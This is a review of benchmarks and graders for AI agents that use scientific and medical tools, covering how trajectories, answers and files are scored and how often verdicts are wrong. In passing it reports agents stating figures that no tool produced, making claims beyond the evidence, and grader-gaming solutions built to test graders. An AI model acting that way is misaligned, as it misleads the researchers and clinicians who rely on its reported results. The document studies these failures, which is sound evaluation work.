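In *CT-Flow*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from radiologists' reports on chest CT scans. A language model, prompted to act as a senior radiologist, extracts facts that rest on a measurement or a clear description, then writes the sequence of tool calls that would verify each fact. For a lung nodule, the sequence includes `segment_total_anatomy`, which outlines the organs, and `measure_max_diameter`. The questions identify findings by position, for example 10 mm below a certain vein, so that an agent can't guess the answer from the name of the disease.

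The test set has 300 multiple-choice questions. The table groups calls with a wrong tool name and calls with wrong arguments together as invalid. CT-Flow-7B is a small model that Gu and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples, and Hulu-Med-7B is a medical model that answered without tools.

| Model | Tool calls per question | Invalid names or arguments per question | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
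| GPT-5.2 | 7.2 | 0.11 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.7 | 0.55 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.42 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.2 | 1.35 | 25.3 |
| CT-Flow-7B | 6.2 | 0.04 | 44.3 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | – | – | 47.0 |

GPT-5.2 made about a fifth as many invalid tool calls as Gemini 3 Pro but answered fewer questions correctly. The model that used no tools scored highest. Tools did help some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 33.7% when it received only individual slices and 44.0% with the tools.

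If each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors falls in a different call, about 95.5% of its calls were valid. The compounding formula then gives about a 65% chance that a run of nine or ten independent calls contains no invalid call. The other 35% of runs wouldn't necessarily fail, because an agent that receives an error message can correct the call. But the agent receives no such message if it makes a valid measurement of the wrong nodule.

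In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, Erdur, Scholz and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 tools for brain MRI, including several that automatically outline tumours. The images stayed on a local computer, and the language model passed only text and file references between the tools. A question about a single scan date took about five tool calls, while one about changes over time took nearly 12.

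Each case has an expected list of tool calls. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent completed. The researchers separately counted missing or wrong steps in preparing and segmenting the images. They also compared a single agent with two kinds of agent team. In the first, a handoff setup, an agent passes the entire history to the next specialist. In the second, one agent calls the others as tools and sends them only a formatted request.

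The table shows some of the results for 75 cases with scans from several dates.

| Model and setup | Preparation errors | Segmentation errors | Precision | Recall | Answer accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, handoffs | 0 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.925 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single agent | 2 | 0 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.924 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 2 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.886 |
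| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents as tools | 34 | 21 | 0.814 | 0.969 | 0.812 |

In the last setup, an unnecessary step could damage later ones. Agents in teams of this kind often ran the skull-removal tool on scans from which the skull had already been removed. This altered the images and made the segmentation less accurate. The repeated step shows up in precision and the error counts but barely affects recall, because the agent still made nearly all the calls on the list.

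Correct tool calls didn't guarantee a correct answer either. GPT-5.4 with handoffs matched the expected list of calls exactly in 64 workflows, but its answers in 17 of them contained at least one error. Erdur and colleagues attribute these errors to the limits of the underlying tools.

Agents sometimes misinterpret the tools' output. One patient had no measurable tumour on two consecutive scans. The agents called this a complete response to treatment, but the reference answer was stable disease, because nothing had changed between the scans.

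### Scoring the answer, the calls or the files

The final answer is usually the easiest part to score, and it is what the doctor needs. But scoring only the answer can give credit for a guess, and it doesn't show which step failed when the answer is wrong. On MedFlowBench's lung task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 for its answers alone and 0.03 when they also needed correct evidence.

Comparing an agent's calls with a reference trajectory helps locate missing and unnecessary steps. The trajectory scores in ABRA and the brain MRI study compare only tool names, so an agent can get full marks for running the right tool on the wrong scan. MedCTA, the medical benchmark with expert-checked trajectories, also scores the arguments.

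A grader can see what the tools did by scoring the files and the state of the viewer. For example, it can measure how much an outline overlaps with an expert's, or check which transform is attached to a scan. The form and value tests for a single tool's output also work here, but testing only the last file may not show where an error began.

An agent may also produce a good file and then not use it. In another MedFlowBench run, VISTA3D outlined a lung tumour, placing its centre within 2 mm of the reference. The agent discarded the outline, picked a point about 21 cm away on the opposite side of the chest, ran the tool again there and reported that location. A grader that only searched the output folder for a good outline would have passed this run.

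The table shows how each method would probably treat some of these failures.

| Failure | Final answer | Names of the tools called | Files and viewer state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong transform on the CT1 scan | Wrong | Can get full marks | Shows the wrong transform |
| Diameters that no tool measured | Wrong | Loses marks if the reference includes a measurement | Contains no measurement |
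| Skull removal on a scan without a skull | May be right or wrong | Loses precision | Contains an extra, altered scan |
| Good lung outline that the agent ignored | Wrong | Can get full marks | Contains both a good and a bad outline |
| Correct guess without using the tools | Right | Loses marks | Contains no supporting file |

Combining the scores into one number can hide all of this. ABRA's overall score is

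*S* = 0.20 · *P* + 0.30 · *E* + 0.50 · *O*

Here *P* compares the agent's calls with the reference, *E* measures how well the calls ran, and *O* is the outcome score. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.45 on the real nodule tasks with an outcome score of 0.00, so a reader who saw only the average might wrongly think it outlined nearly half of the nodules.

### When several sequences are valid

The main objection to reference trajectories is that there is often more than one good way to do a task. An agent can look up the criteria for tumour growth before or after it segments the scans, with the same result. If the benchmark accepts only one order, it penalises agents for a harmless difference.

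ABRA and the brain MRI study therefore ignore order. They count how often each tool appears in both lists, however the agent arranged the calls. ABRA calculates *P* as

*P* = max(0, *F*₁ − min(0.30, 0.05 · *n*))

where *F*₁ combines precision and recall, and *n* is the number of calls beyond the length of the reference. An agent that makes the right calls in a different order gets 1.

This resolves the objection about order, but not the one about different tools. In one ABRA task, the agent must outline a nodule with "a circle or polygon", but the five-call reference uses the circle tool for this step. An agent that draws a polygon but otherwise follows the reference matches four of the five calls, so its precision, recall and *P* are all 0.8, even if the polygon is perfect.

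An agent can also lose marks for taking a shorter route. In the breast-report task with a simulated detector, the reference has three calls, which list the scans, run the detector and submit the report. The prompt already identifies the loaded scan, so the agent can skip the first call. If it does, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its score is again 0.8. Eight of the ten models had this planning score, and seven of those eight had a perfect outcome. Maksudov and colleagues generated the references from templates, and no radiologist has checked them. The team plans to record radiologists doing the same tasks, which could supply several accepted routes for each.

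A score that ignores order is also too lenient when order matters. Suppose the reference sequence is to register a scan, apply the transform, segment the tumour and measure it. An agent that segments and measures before it applies the transform uses the same four tools and gets full marks, although its measurements come from the unaligned scan.

A benchmark could instead enforce only the order that the data requires. The scorer would trace each file back to the call that produced it and check that each tool received the right version. The agent could look up the growth criteria at any point before applying them, but it would have to segment the aligned scan if the task requires one. The scorer would fail the run with the wrong transform because the later CT1 scan traces back to the FLAIR registration, even though the agent called the right tools in a sensible order.

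## Whether a scientific question needs the tool

Tracing each file back to the call that produced it shows how an agent reached its answer. Most collections of scientific questions lack this check and only compare the answer with a reference. An agent that answers correctly may have run the tool and used the result, but it may also have known or guessed the answer, or run the tool and ignored the result. On MedCTA's tasks, GPT-5.4 scored higher with no tools than with the right ones supplied.

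*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical example. The question is whether it would be easy or difficult to replace pUC18, a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) in *E. coli* bacteria, with another plasmid. Claude Sonnet 4 made six tool calls. One failed because a database file was missing, and another returned a difficulty score of 8.54 out of 10. The model answered that the swap is difficult because each cell holds so many copies of pUC18, and a judge marked this correct. A biology student could give the same answer from memory. The model also estimated a success rate of about 60%. That figure doesn't appear in the printed tool results, and the reference answer gives no success rate to check it against.

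### Tool necessity and tool correctness

Tool necessity means that a given model can't answer a question reliably without the tool. This holds when the model's chance of answering correctly is close to the rate for guessing without the tool (*p*₀) and much higher with it (*p*₁). Tool correctness is a property of a run rather than of a question, and means that the tool received valid input and returned the right result.

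Whether a question needs a tool does not depend on whether the tool runs correctly. No model can give from memory the 1,024 numbers that UNI returns for an image, so a question about them needs UNI, even if the wrapper skips the colour rescaling and returns the wrong numbers. ESMFold can run perfectly and still be unnecessary, as when it predicts the structure of a protein as familiar as human haemoglobin.

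Agents therefore tend to need a tool to answer questions about its raw output, but often don't need it for questions about a scientific conclusion. Even when they need the tool, they may ignore its result, as some models did on ToolFailBench.

### How ToolGate selects questions

In *ToolGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method for generating questions and testing whether answering each one requires the tool. They tried it in one domain, with FEniCSx, which solves differential equations by dividing a shape into small elements. FEniCSx is numerical software, not a trained model, but an agent has to write code to run it, much as it would for ESMFold.

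GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote 500 candidates. Each has a question, four possible answers, a proposed correct answer and a script that computes it. A candidate has to pass three filters:

1. **Script check.** A program runs the script without showing it the proposed answer. The script has to finish and print that answer.
2. **No-tool screen.** A model sees only the question and the options, and answers three times with the options in a different order. If it is right at least twice, ToolGate rejects the candidate as too easy.
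3. **Tool run.** An agent with FEniCSx has 300 seconds to solve the question in a fresh workspace, without seeing the script or the proposed answer. ToolGate keeps the question if the agent succeeds.

One question describes a square that is divided into triangles and then distorted by a formula. It gives an equation to solve on the new shape and asks for an integral to six decimal places. The options are 0.058996, 0.060723, 0.060074 and 0.061291. GPT-5.4, without tools, chose 0.060074 three times. The agent with FEniCSx chose 0.060723, which matched the script's result.

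Zhang and colleagues used one no-tool screen while generating the questions. They later applied three stricter screens, in sequence, to the 478 candidates that had passed the script check.

| Filter | Candidates | Removed | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script check | 500 | 22 | 478 |
| GPT-5.4, no tools | 478 | 127 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 351 | 95 | 256 |
| GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, no tools | 256 | 121 | 135 |
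| GPT-5.5 agent with FEniCSx | 135 | 5 | 130 |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 130 | 2 | 128 |

About a quarter of the candidate questions passed screening. Almost all the candidates had a working script, so the main reason for rejection was that models could pick the right answer without running anything.

### Wrong answers that pass the script check

The script check confirms that the script produces the proposed answer, but not that it computes what the question asks. A later audit found the same fault in handling FEniCSx's data layout in 97 of the 130 questions that passed the tool run. The audit left five others unresolved, and the remaining 28 may have different faults.

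An agent that had never seen the scripts still reached the proposed answer on all 97. GPT-5.5 both wrote and solved the questions, so it probably made the same mistake twice. Using another company's model didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.8, with FEniCSx, solved 209 of 212 questions from an earlier pool and timed out on the other three. The published counts imply that at least 35 of those 212 had the fault, so Opus agreed with the proposed answer on at least 32 faulty questions. The multiple-choice format may have contributed, because an agent whose result isn't among the options has a reason to keep trying calculations until one matches.

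These questions may well need FEniCSx, but their reference answers are unreliable, so an agent could lose marks for handling the data layout correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a filter for this fault. That would help with FEniCSx, but each piece of software would need its own filter.

### Luck and hints in the no-tool screen

The screen used during generation always showed the options in their original order. GPT-5.5 put the proposed answer at C in 43.9% of the candidates, and GPT-5.4 chose C in 66% of its calls. GPT-5.4 was therefore right 86.0% of the time when the answer was C and 29.4% of the time otherwise. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options, 191 of the 260 candidates the screen had rejected as easy no longer counted as easy.

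Even after shuffling, the size of the numbers can still give away the answer. In 80% of the candidates, the proposed answer is one of the two middle values, so a model that picked randomly between those two would be right 40% of the time, compared with 25% if it picked randomly among all four.

Luck matters too. A model that guesses blindly among four options gets at least two out of three right with probability

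3 · (1/4)² · (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64 ≈ 16%

The GPT-5.4 screen removed 127 of 478 candidates, and blind guessing would therefore have removed about 75. Three such screens in a row would remove about 40% of the questions through guessing alone, even if every question needed the tool. Screens also keep some questions that a model can answer without the tool. If a model has a 40% chance of answering a question this way, the question survives one screen about 65% of the time.

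The GPT-5.5 screen results are less likely to be explained by luck. GPT-5.5 solved 49 of the 256 candidates with reasoning switched off, not far above the 40 expected from guessing, and 121 with medium reasoning. With more reasoning, the model could evidently answer many questions without the software, so a stronger model may not need the tool for a question that requires it today. Whether a question needs the tool also varies between models of similar age, as GPT-5.4 and Opus differed on 35% of the 478 candidates.

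The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of FEniCSx, because the model without tools had to answer directly, while the agent with FEniCSx could also write Python, run it and try again. An agent with Python but without FEniCSx would be a better control, because it might write its own solver. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference they measured reflects these other advantages as well as access to the software. They also point out that some questions aren't conceptually hard and need a computer only because they ask for six decimal places.

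### Questions that no current agent can solve

Using the tool run to select questions creates a different bias. Suppose a pool contains 100 sound questions and the best current agent can solve 70. If the benchmark keeps only those 70, the agent scores 100% despite being unable to solve the other 30. A better agent that solves all 100 would get the same score.

ToolGate's last filter did little harm, since it removed only five of 135 candidate questions. Those five may be too hard, badly worded or just slow to compute, and only a human reviewer could tell which. But GPT-5.5 had already limited the pool by writing the questions and the scripts to solve them, since it was unlikely to propose anything far beyond its own ability. Dropping the last filter would therefore add few hard questions. Zhang and colleagues accept that the pool isn't suitable for ranking the strong agents used to build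 it.

The questions also cover a narrow range. Of the 212 questions in the earlier pool, 210 belonged to two families, one on interpolation and one on distorted shapes. The filters probably caused this too, because the generator's input included which of its recent candidates had passed, but no instruction to vary the topic.

Human-written solutions, like those in ToolArena, would let a benchmark keep sound questions that every agent fails.

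### SciAgentGym

SciAgentGym is an environment with 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. Its benchmark, SciAgentBench, has 259 tasks with 1,134 sub-questions. In their reference solutions, 79% of the tasks need at least four steps, and some need eight or more.

The benchmark is easier than it sounds from the number of tools, because the agent sees only those relevant to the task. Many are wrappers around standard packages such as RDKit for chemistry and BioPython for biology. The environment has a data type for protein structures, but only 32 tasks are in the life sciences, and none of the printed examples runs a protein-structure predictor. Shen and colleagues accepted tools with a pass rate of at least 75% in automated unit tests, so some may have known faults.

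A task counts as solved only if every sub-question is correct. A second score, SPL, lowers the credit for long solutions:

SPL = (1/*N*) · Σ *S*ᵢ · *L*ᵢ / max(*P*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *S*ᵢ is 1 if task *i* is solved and 0 otherwise, *L*ᵢ is the length of the reference solution, and *P*ᵢ is the length of the agent's solution. A correct answer scores 0.67 if the agent takes six steps instead of four, and 1 if it answers from memory without calling any tools. Neither score depends on which tools the agent called or what arguments it used.

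Shen and colleagues did run every model without tools as well. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra thinking | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Average of all 19 models | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Average, life sciences only | 11.7 | 20.1 |

Tools raised scores by only five percentage points on average, and GPT-5 solved almost a third of the tasks without them. When it had tools, it made only 3.41 calls per task, so it probably worked out many of the steps by itself. The gain was largest in the life sciences, but that group has only 32 tasks, so one task changes the score by about three points.

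Shen and colleagues' choice of tasks affects this comparison. They dropped any task on which four models, including GPT-5, averaged more than 50% without tools. A task that one or two of the four can always answer could still pass this filter, so passing it doesn't show that a task needs tools. The filter also selects tasks on which GPT-5 happened to do badly without tools, which probably makes its gain from tools look larger.

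The judge can mark a wrong answer as correct, too. In one task, the agent has to find the load that a steel frame can bear, first in one direction and then with the force reversed. The reference answers are 189.6 and 68.9 kilonewtons, in that order. An agent based on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B called the right tool for both directions, but reported 68.90 first and 194.89 second. The judge marked this as correct, although the loads for the two directions were swapped.

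### SciToolEval and OpenSciToolBench

*SciToolAgent* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SciToolEval, a set of 531 questions in biology, chemistry and materials science. One tool is enough for 152 questions, and the other 379 need several. The underlying tool collection has more than 500 tools, including ESMFold.

GPT-4o wrote each question from the descriptions of the tools, then ran the tools to produce the reference answer, and three experts reviewed the results. The benchmark scores whether the agent finished, whether it chose the right tools in the right order, and whether its answer was right, with GPT-4o judging the last two. It does not check the arguments of each call. As in Tool-Genesis, a bug in a tool can carry over into the reference answer. No model was tested on the questions without tools, so it is unknown how many of them need one.

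Ding and colleagues also had their agent, SciToolAgent, design proteins and predict their structures with ESMFold. This demonstration was not part of the benchmark, and there were no reference structures to compare the predictions with.

*SciToolAgent-Evo* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newer OpenSciToolBench, which has 900 questions and is built from the same tool collection. The reference chains have one to ten tools, about three on average. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions, another model screened them, and human reviewers rejected about one in seven of those that passed. Questions at the lowest of four levels contain a hint about the tool, while those at the highest require the agent to plan an investigation.

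SciToolAgent-Evo, the agent introduced in the same paper, did best. The table compares it with ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Both used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Level | Tools in the reference chain | SciToolAgent-Evo: right tools / right answer (%) | ReAct: right tools / right answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–2 | 83.8 / 82.2 | 75.2 / 72.1 |
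| 2 | 2–4 | 82.1 / 79.7 | 58.8 / 53.7 |
| 3 | 3–6 | 68.2 / 65.1 | 41.5 / 36.5 |
| 4 | 5–10 | 35.5 / 33.6 | 27.6 / 23.7 |
| All | 1–10 | 69.5 / 67.3 | 52.9 / 48.7 |

On SciToolEval, the new agent scored 82.8% with GPT-5.4 mini, while the original SciToolAgent scored 51.2%. SciToolAgent's 51.2% isn't comparable to the 94% it scored in 2025, because Tang and colleagues treated half of the tools as unknown in the new comparison and gave the agent minimal information about them.

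The tool and answer scores are close at every level. If agents often answered from memory, they would get some answers right with the wrong tools, and the answer score could rise above the tool score. But agents have little chance to answer from memory here, because each method plans a chain of tools, a program runs it, and a model then summarises the output. The "Direct" baseline skips the reasoning before the plan but still runs tools, so its 36% with GPT-5.4 mini isn't a no-tool score.

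Some of the questions clearly don't need a tool. One asks whether, among propionamide, methane, ethane and butane, the compound with an amide bond also has the most heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen). Anyone who knows the formulas can work out that it does, because propionamide, which has the amide bond, has five heavy atoms and butane has four. Also, 146 of the 900 questions are true-or-false, so a coin toss would get about half of those right.

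OpenSciToolBench includes a protein-structure task, but the structure may not affect the answer. The agent has to generate a random DNA sequence, analyse it, translate part of it into a protein, predict the protein's structure, and compute how water-repellent and soluble the protein is. It then judges whether the DNA is suitable for use in mammalian cells. Both protein properties can be estimated from the amino-acid sequence alone, so a wrong structure could go unnoticed. Also, unless every run uses the same random seed, each agent gets a different DNA sequence, and a fixed reference answer can't be right for all of them.

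| Benchmark | Checks the tool calls | Checks the answer | Tests whether the tool is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolGate | No | Yes | For each question |
| SciAgentGym | Only the length of the solution | Yes | For the benchmark as a whole |
| SciToolEval | Choice and order of tools | Yes | No |
| OpenSciToolBench | Choice and order of tools | Yes | No |

### Agents that write their own code

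Other benchmarks provide no list of tools. The agent writes whatever code it wants, and the benchmark grades the scientific result.

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, released Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 in August 2026. It has 70 tasks from the natural sciences, mathematics and engineering, selected from 920 proposals. Tests written for each task check the agent's output files, such as analyses, simulations and proofs. At release, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 30.0%. By October, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. In the life sciences, the two models scored 59.6% and 54.4%.

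Terminal-Bench selects tasks in the opposite way to ToolGate. The target was for the best models to solve only 10–20% of the tasks at release, so the low scores in August were partly a result of the design. Before accepting a task, reviewers use trial runs, including one of a reference solution, to confirm that it is solvable, and they also run an agent that tries to cheat. These checks let the benchmark keep tasks that no current agent can do.

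*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, selected from 647 candidates. Agents analyse real experimental data in a container that has all the necessary libraries installed but no internet access. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.38 out of 100, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 scored 57.31. The judge was also Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a gap this small doesn't show which agent is better, even though the judge didn't know which model it was grading. Common failures included choosing an unsuitable procedure, failing to combine different kinds of evidence, and not correcting mistakes.

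Grading the result credits any valid method, but it shows little about whether agents can run a specialised model. One Terminal-Bench-Science task on melanoma supplies finished segmentation masks, so the agent can analyse the tumour without running a segmentation network. SciWorkBench preinstalls libraries, which removes much of the installation work that TM-Bench tests.

Real requests are less tidy. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 178 requests from users of a scientific agent and had three language models judge both the reply and any files. The agent left no file in 47.9% of the 1,602 runs, though some requests may not have required one. The judges found claims that went beyond the evidence in 31.4% of their assessments.

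A benchmark could test whether a task needs a tool by removing that tool. Suppose a container includes ESMFold and a task seems to need a predicted structure. The evaluator would run the same agent several times with ESMFold's weights and several times without them, leaving Python and everything else unchanged. If the scores were about the same, the task wouldn't need ESMFold for that agent. If the scores fell without the weights, the evaluator would still have to compare the predicted structure with a reference run to check whether the agent had used ESMFold correctly.

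## How far a benchmark's verdict can be trusted

A benchmark can make two kinds of error. It can accept a bad run (a false pass), as when an ESMFold wrapper writes a placeholder structure and reports success. It can also reject a good run (a false fail), as when a correct UNI wrapper produces a vector that differs from the reference by slightly more than a tight tolerance allows.

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share *g* of tasks. The grader fails a share *f* of its good runs and passes a share *p* of its bad ones. The published score is then

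score = *g* · (1 − *f*) + (1 − *g*) · *p*

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% (*g* = 0.6), and the grader rejects 10% of correct runs (*f* = 0.1) and accepts 15% of incorrect ones (*p* = 0.15). The agent's score is 0.6, which matches its true success rate even though 12% of the verdicts are wrong, because the grader wrongly rejects as many runs as it wrongly accepts. These errors still distort comparisons between agents. If *f* and *p* are the same for both agents, the grader multiplies the true difference between their success rates by 1 − *f* − *p*, here 0.75, so a 20-point lead appears as 15 points.

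### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked how often official verdicts are wrong. They ran agents on four benchmarks of general tool use. BFCL v4 compares a simulator's state with an expected state. τ²-Bench has the agent serve a simulated customer, then checks the database and the agent's messages. MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench offer tools through the Model Context Protocol and use a language model as the judge.

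Three experts read the full record of each run, including the tool outputs and the changes to the environment, and decided whether the user got what they asked for. When they disagreed, they settled on a shared verdict. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Wrong verdicts | Share wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 112 | 11 | 9.8 |
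| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5 |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0 |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5 |
| All | 496 | 92 | 18.5 |

Many of BFCL's grading errors came from comparing details that didn't matter to the task. In one group of 50 tasks, the grader failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the simulator's state didn't match the reference. In some of those 20, the agent really had skipped an action. Others differed from the reference only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request, and in some cases the grader stopped the run before the agent could correct itself.

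On τ²-Bench, eight of the 11 errors were false fails. In one, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708, but the grader searches the answer for "1628", a total that still includes the cancelled flights. In one of the three false passes, a customer wants to return two orders. The agent transfers the customer to a human without using the return tool, and passes because the expected result was an unchanged database.

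LiveMCPBench can grade the same behaviour by different criteria from one run to the next, because a language model writes new criteria from the task description for every run before a second call applies them. In 23 complete reruns of one setup, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the 95 tasks were independent and each had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. So either few of the tasks have a stable result, or something raises or lowers scores across a whole run. The agent also redid the tasks each time, so the judge's share of the variation is unknown. Regrading one fixed set of runs 23 times would measure it.

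The 18.5% figure is only as reliable as the experts' judgment. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how much the three experts agreed before settling their differences, and the flight example oddly appears under τ²-Bench's retail tasks. They also have their own benchmark to promote, Tool-Veritas, whose verdicts matched the experts' in 95.5% of cases, but on different tasks. They report whether the errors raised or lowered scores only for τ²-Bench, where the official score was about 4.5 points too low. Scores on the other three benchmarks could be too high or too low.

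### What carries over to scientific tools

None of the four benchmarks runs a domain model, so the 18.5% figure doesn't apply to scientific tools. But scientific benchmarks have the same faults that caused it.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software setup. In ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks, they found 12 defects that its developers confirmed. One task tells the agent to analyse `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another asks for a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules, but the grader searches for the name "Foscarnet". An agent that follows the instructions in either task fails. Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark's tasks before release.

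BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, has a less obvious version of the problem. One reference solution silently drops two samples before testing for genes with changed activity, and another adjusts for sex although the question doesn't mention it. The expected number then depends on a choice the agent can't see, and the same may be true of the p-values in TM-Bench's PathFinder task.

Scientific graders can be too lenient as well. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested graders by giving them answers already known to be right or wrong. In Agents' Last Exam, a collection of difficult agent tasks, it confirmed that the graders of 27 out of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. The grader for a survival analysis only searches the agent's script for certain text patterns, so it passes a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers. Another grader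 checks a list of genes but doesn't deduct points for genes that don't belong on it. Of the 158 suspected defects that a second model tried and failed to refute, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made one too strict.

This seems to conflict with the τ²-Bench audit, where false fails were more common, probably because the methods differed. Vaghasiya's experts judged what agents actually did, while the *Veritas* team built near-misses designed to pass the grader, which can reveal flaws that no agent has exploited yet. The *Veritas* team found no false fails on τ²-Bench's airline and banking tasks, but its correct alternatives only added a harmless extra step to the reference solution, which is an easy case for a grader.

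The language model that judges answers in MCP-Atlas is instructed to allow a 5% error in numbers. It nevertheless rejected values that were 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks, and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. These mistakes matter for any tool that returns a measurement. A program can do this comparison without error, so there is little reason to give it to a language model.

The clearest clinical case is MedAgentBench, in which agents work with a simulated patient-record system. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the benchmark's tool returns the message "executed successfully" for each new entry but never writes anything. The grader then accepts that message as evidence. The benchmark's own paper explains the simplification, but the agent isn't given this explanation. The grader doesn't read the record back in any of the 150 tasks that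 should change one. The published success rates for these tasks, up to 71.33%, therefore measure whether an agent sent the right content, not whether an order would reach a patient's file.

People who reread the runs can find such errors, but they tend to look for only one kind. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reviewers examined the agents' failures and found that nine of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures. They were studying why agents fail, so they were unlikely to find runs that had wrongly passed.

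### What 15 tools can support

TM-Bench counts whole tools, and by that measure ToolMaker's main result is 80%. The same result is 88% (37 of 42) when counted by held-out invocation and 94% when counted by unit test.

A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain that 80% is. The Wilson interval suits small samples. For an observed share *s* of *n* tasks, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

[*s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* · √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

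With *s* = 0.8 and *n* = 15, the interval is (0.928 ± 0.240) / 1.256, or about 55% to 93%. The result is compatible with a system that builds slightly more than half of such tools and with one that rarely fails.

Using the 124 tests instead gives a much narrower interval, 88% to 97%, but it is wrong because the formula assumes independent observations. All the tests for one tool depend on the same installation and the same code. OpenHands, for example, lost 63 tests to just seven failed installations. A common correction divides the number of tests by

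*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

where *m* is the average number of tests per tool, here 8.3, and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one tool are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). ToolMaker's results give a *ρ* of about 0.55 and a *D* of about 5, so the 124 tests contain roughly as much information as 25 independent ones. This is a crude estimate, since nnU-Net alone, which failed all four of its tests, has a large effect on it.

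Fifteen tools are still enough to detect a large difference. ToolMaker and OpenHands attempted the same tasks, and ToolMaker did better on all nine where their results differed. If the two systems were equally good, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 · (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%.

### One run per task

An agent that always builds the same 12 of 15 tools and an agent that has an 80% chance of building each of the 15 can get the same score on a single run. A laboratory would much prefer the first, because it could learn which tools to trust.

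Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues measured this variation with real domain models in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). Their four main tasks include predicting how RNA molecules fold and using images to estimate how far away galaxies are. The agent got the model weights and a working environment, but had to choose a model and write the code to run it. The researchers varied several factors, including the instructions, the time limit and the language model, and ran each configuration five times.

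In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. For RNA folding the figure was 72%. The time limits were only 5 to 20 minutes, so more generous ones might reduce this. But the scores of finished runs varied too. Even after leaving out runs that did no better than a trivial answer, differences between configurations explained only 46.1% of the variance, and the rest came from repeating the same configuration. That share, *R*, is also the reliability of one run. Averaging *k* runs raises it to

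*R*ₖ = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

With *R* = 0.461, five runs give a reliability of 0.81, which is consistent with the researchers' advice to use about five. Completion also varied between repeated runs of two medical tasks, one of which involved diagnosing electrocardiograms.

Larger benchmarks average out some of the noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even among agents whose language model ran at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. A typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points. If tasks on a 15-tool benchmark varied as much, the standard deviation would be √(500/15), or 5.8, times as large, which is almost nine points. One tool is worth 6.7 points on such a benchmark.

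An average also doesn't show how often an agent can repeat a success. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The last figure matters most to someone who wants to run the same analysis every week.

### Tasks chosen because they work, and tasks that stop working

TM-Bench contains only repositories that its makers managed to install, so its score applies only to repositories that can be installed. If only 60% of published repositories can still be installed, an agent that succeeds on 80% of those would succeed on 48% of all published repositories. The Wilson interval doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the ones the user cares about.

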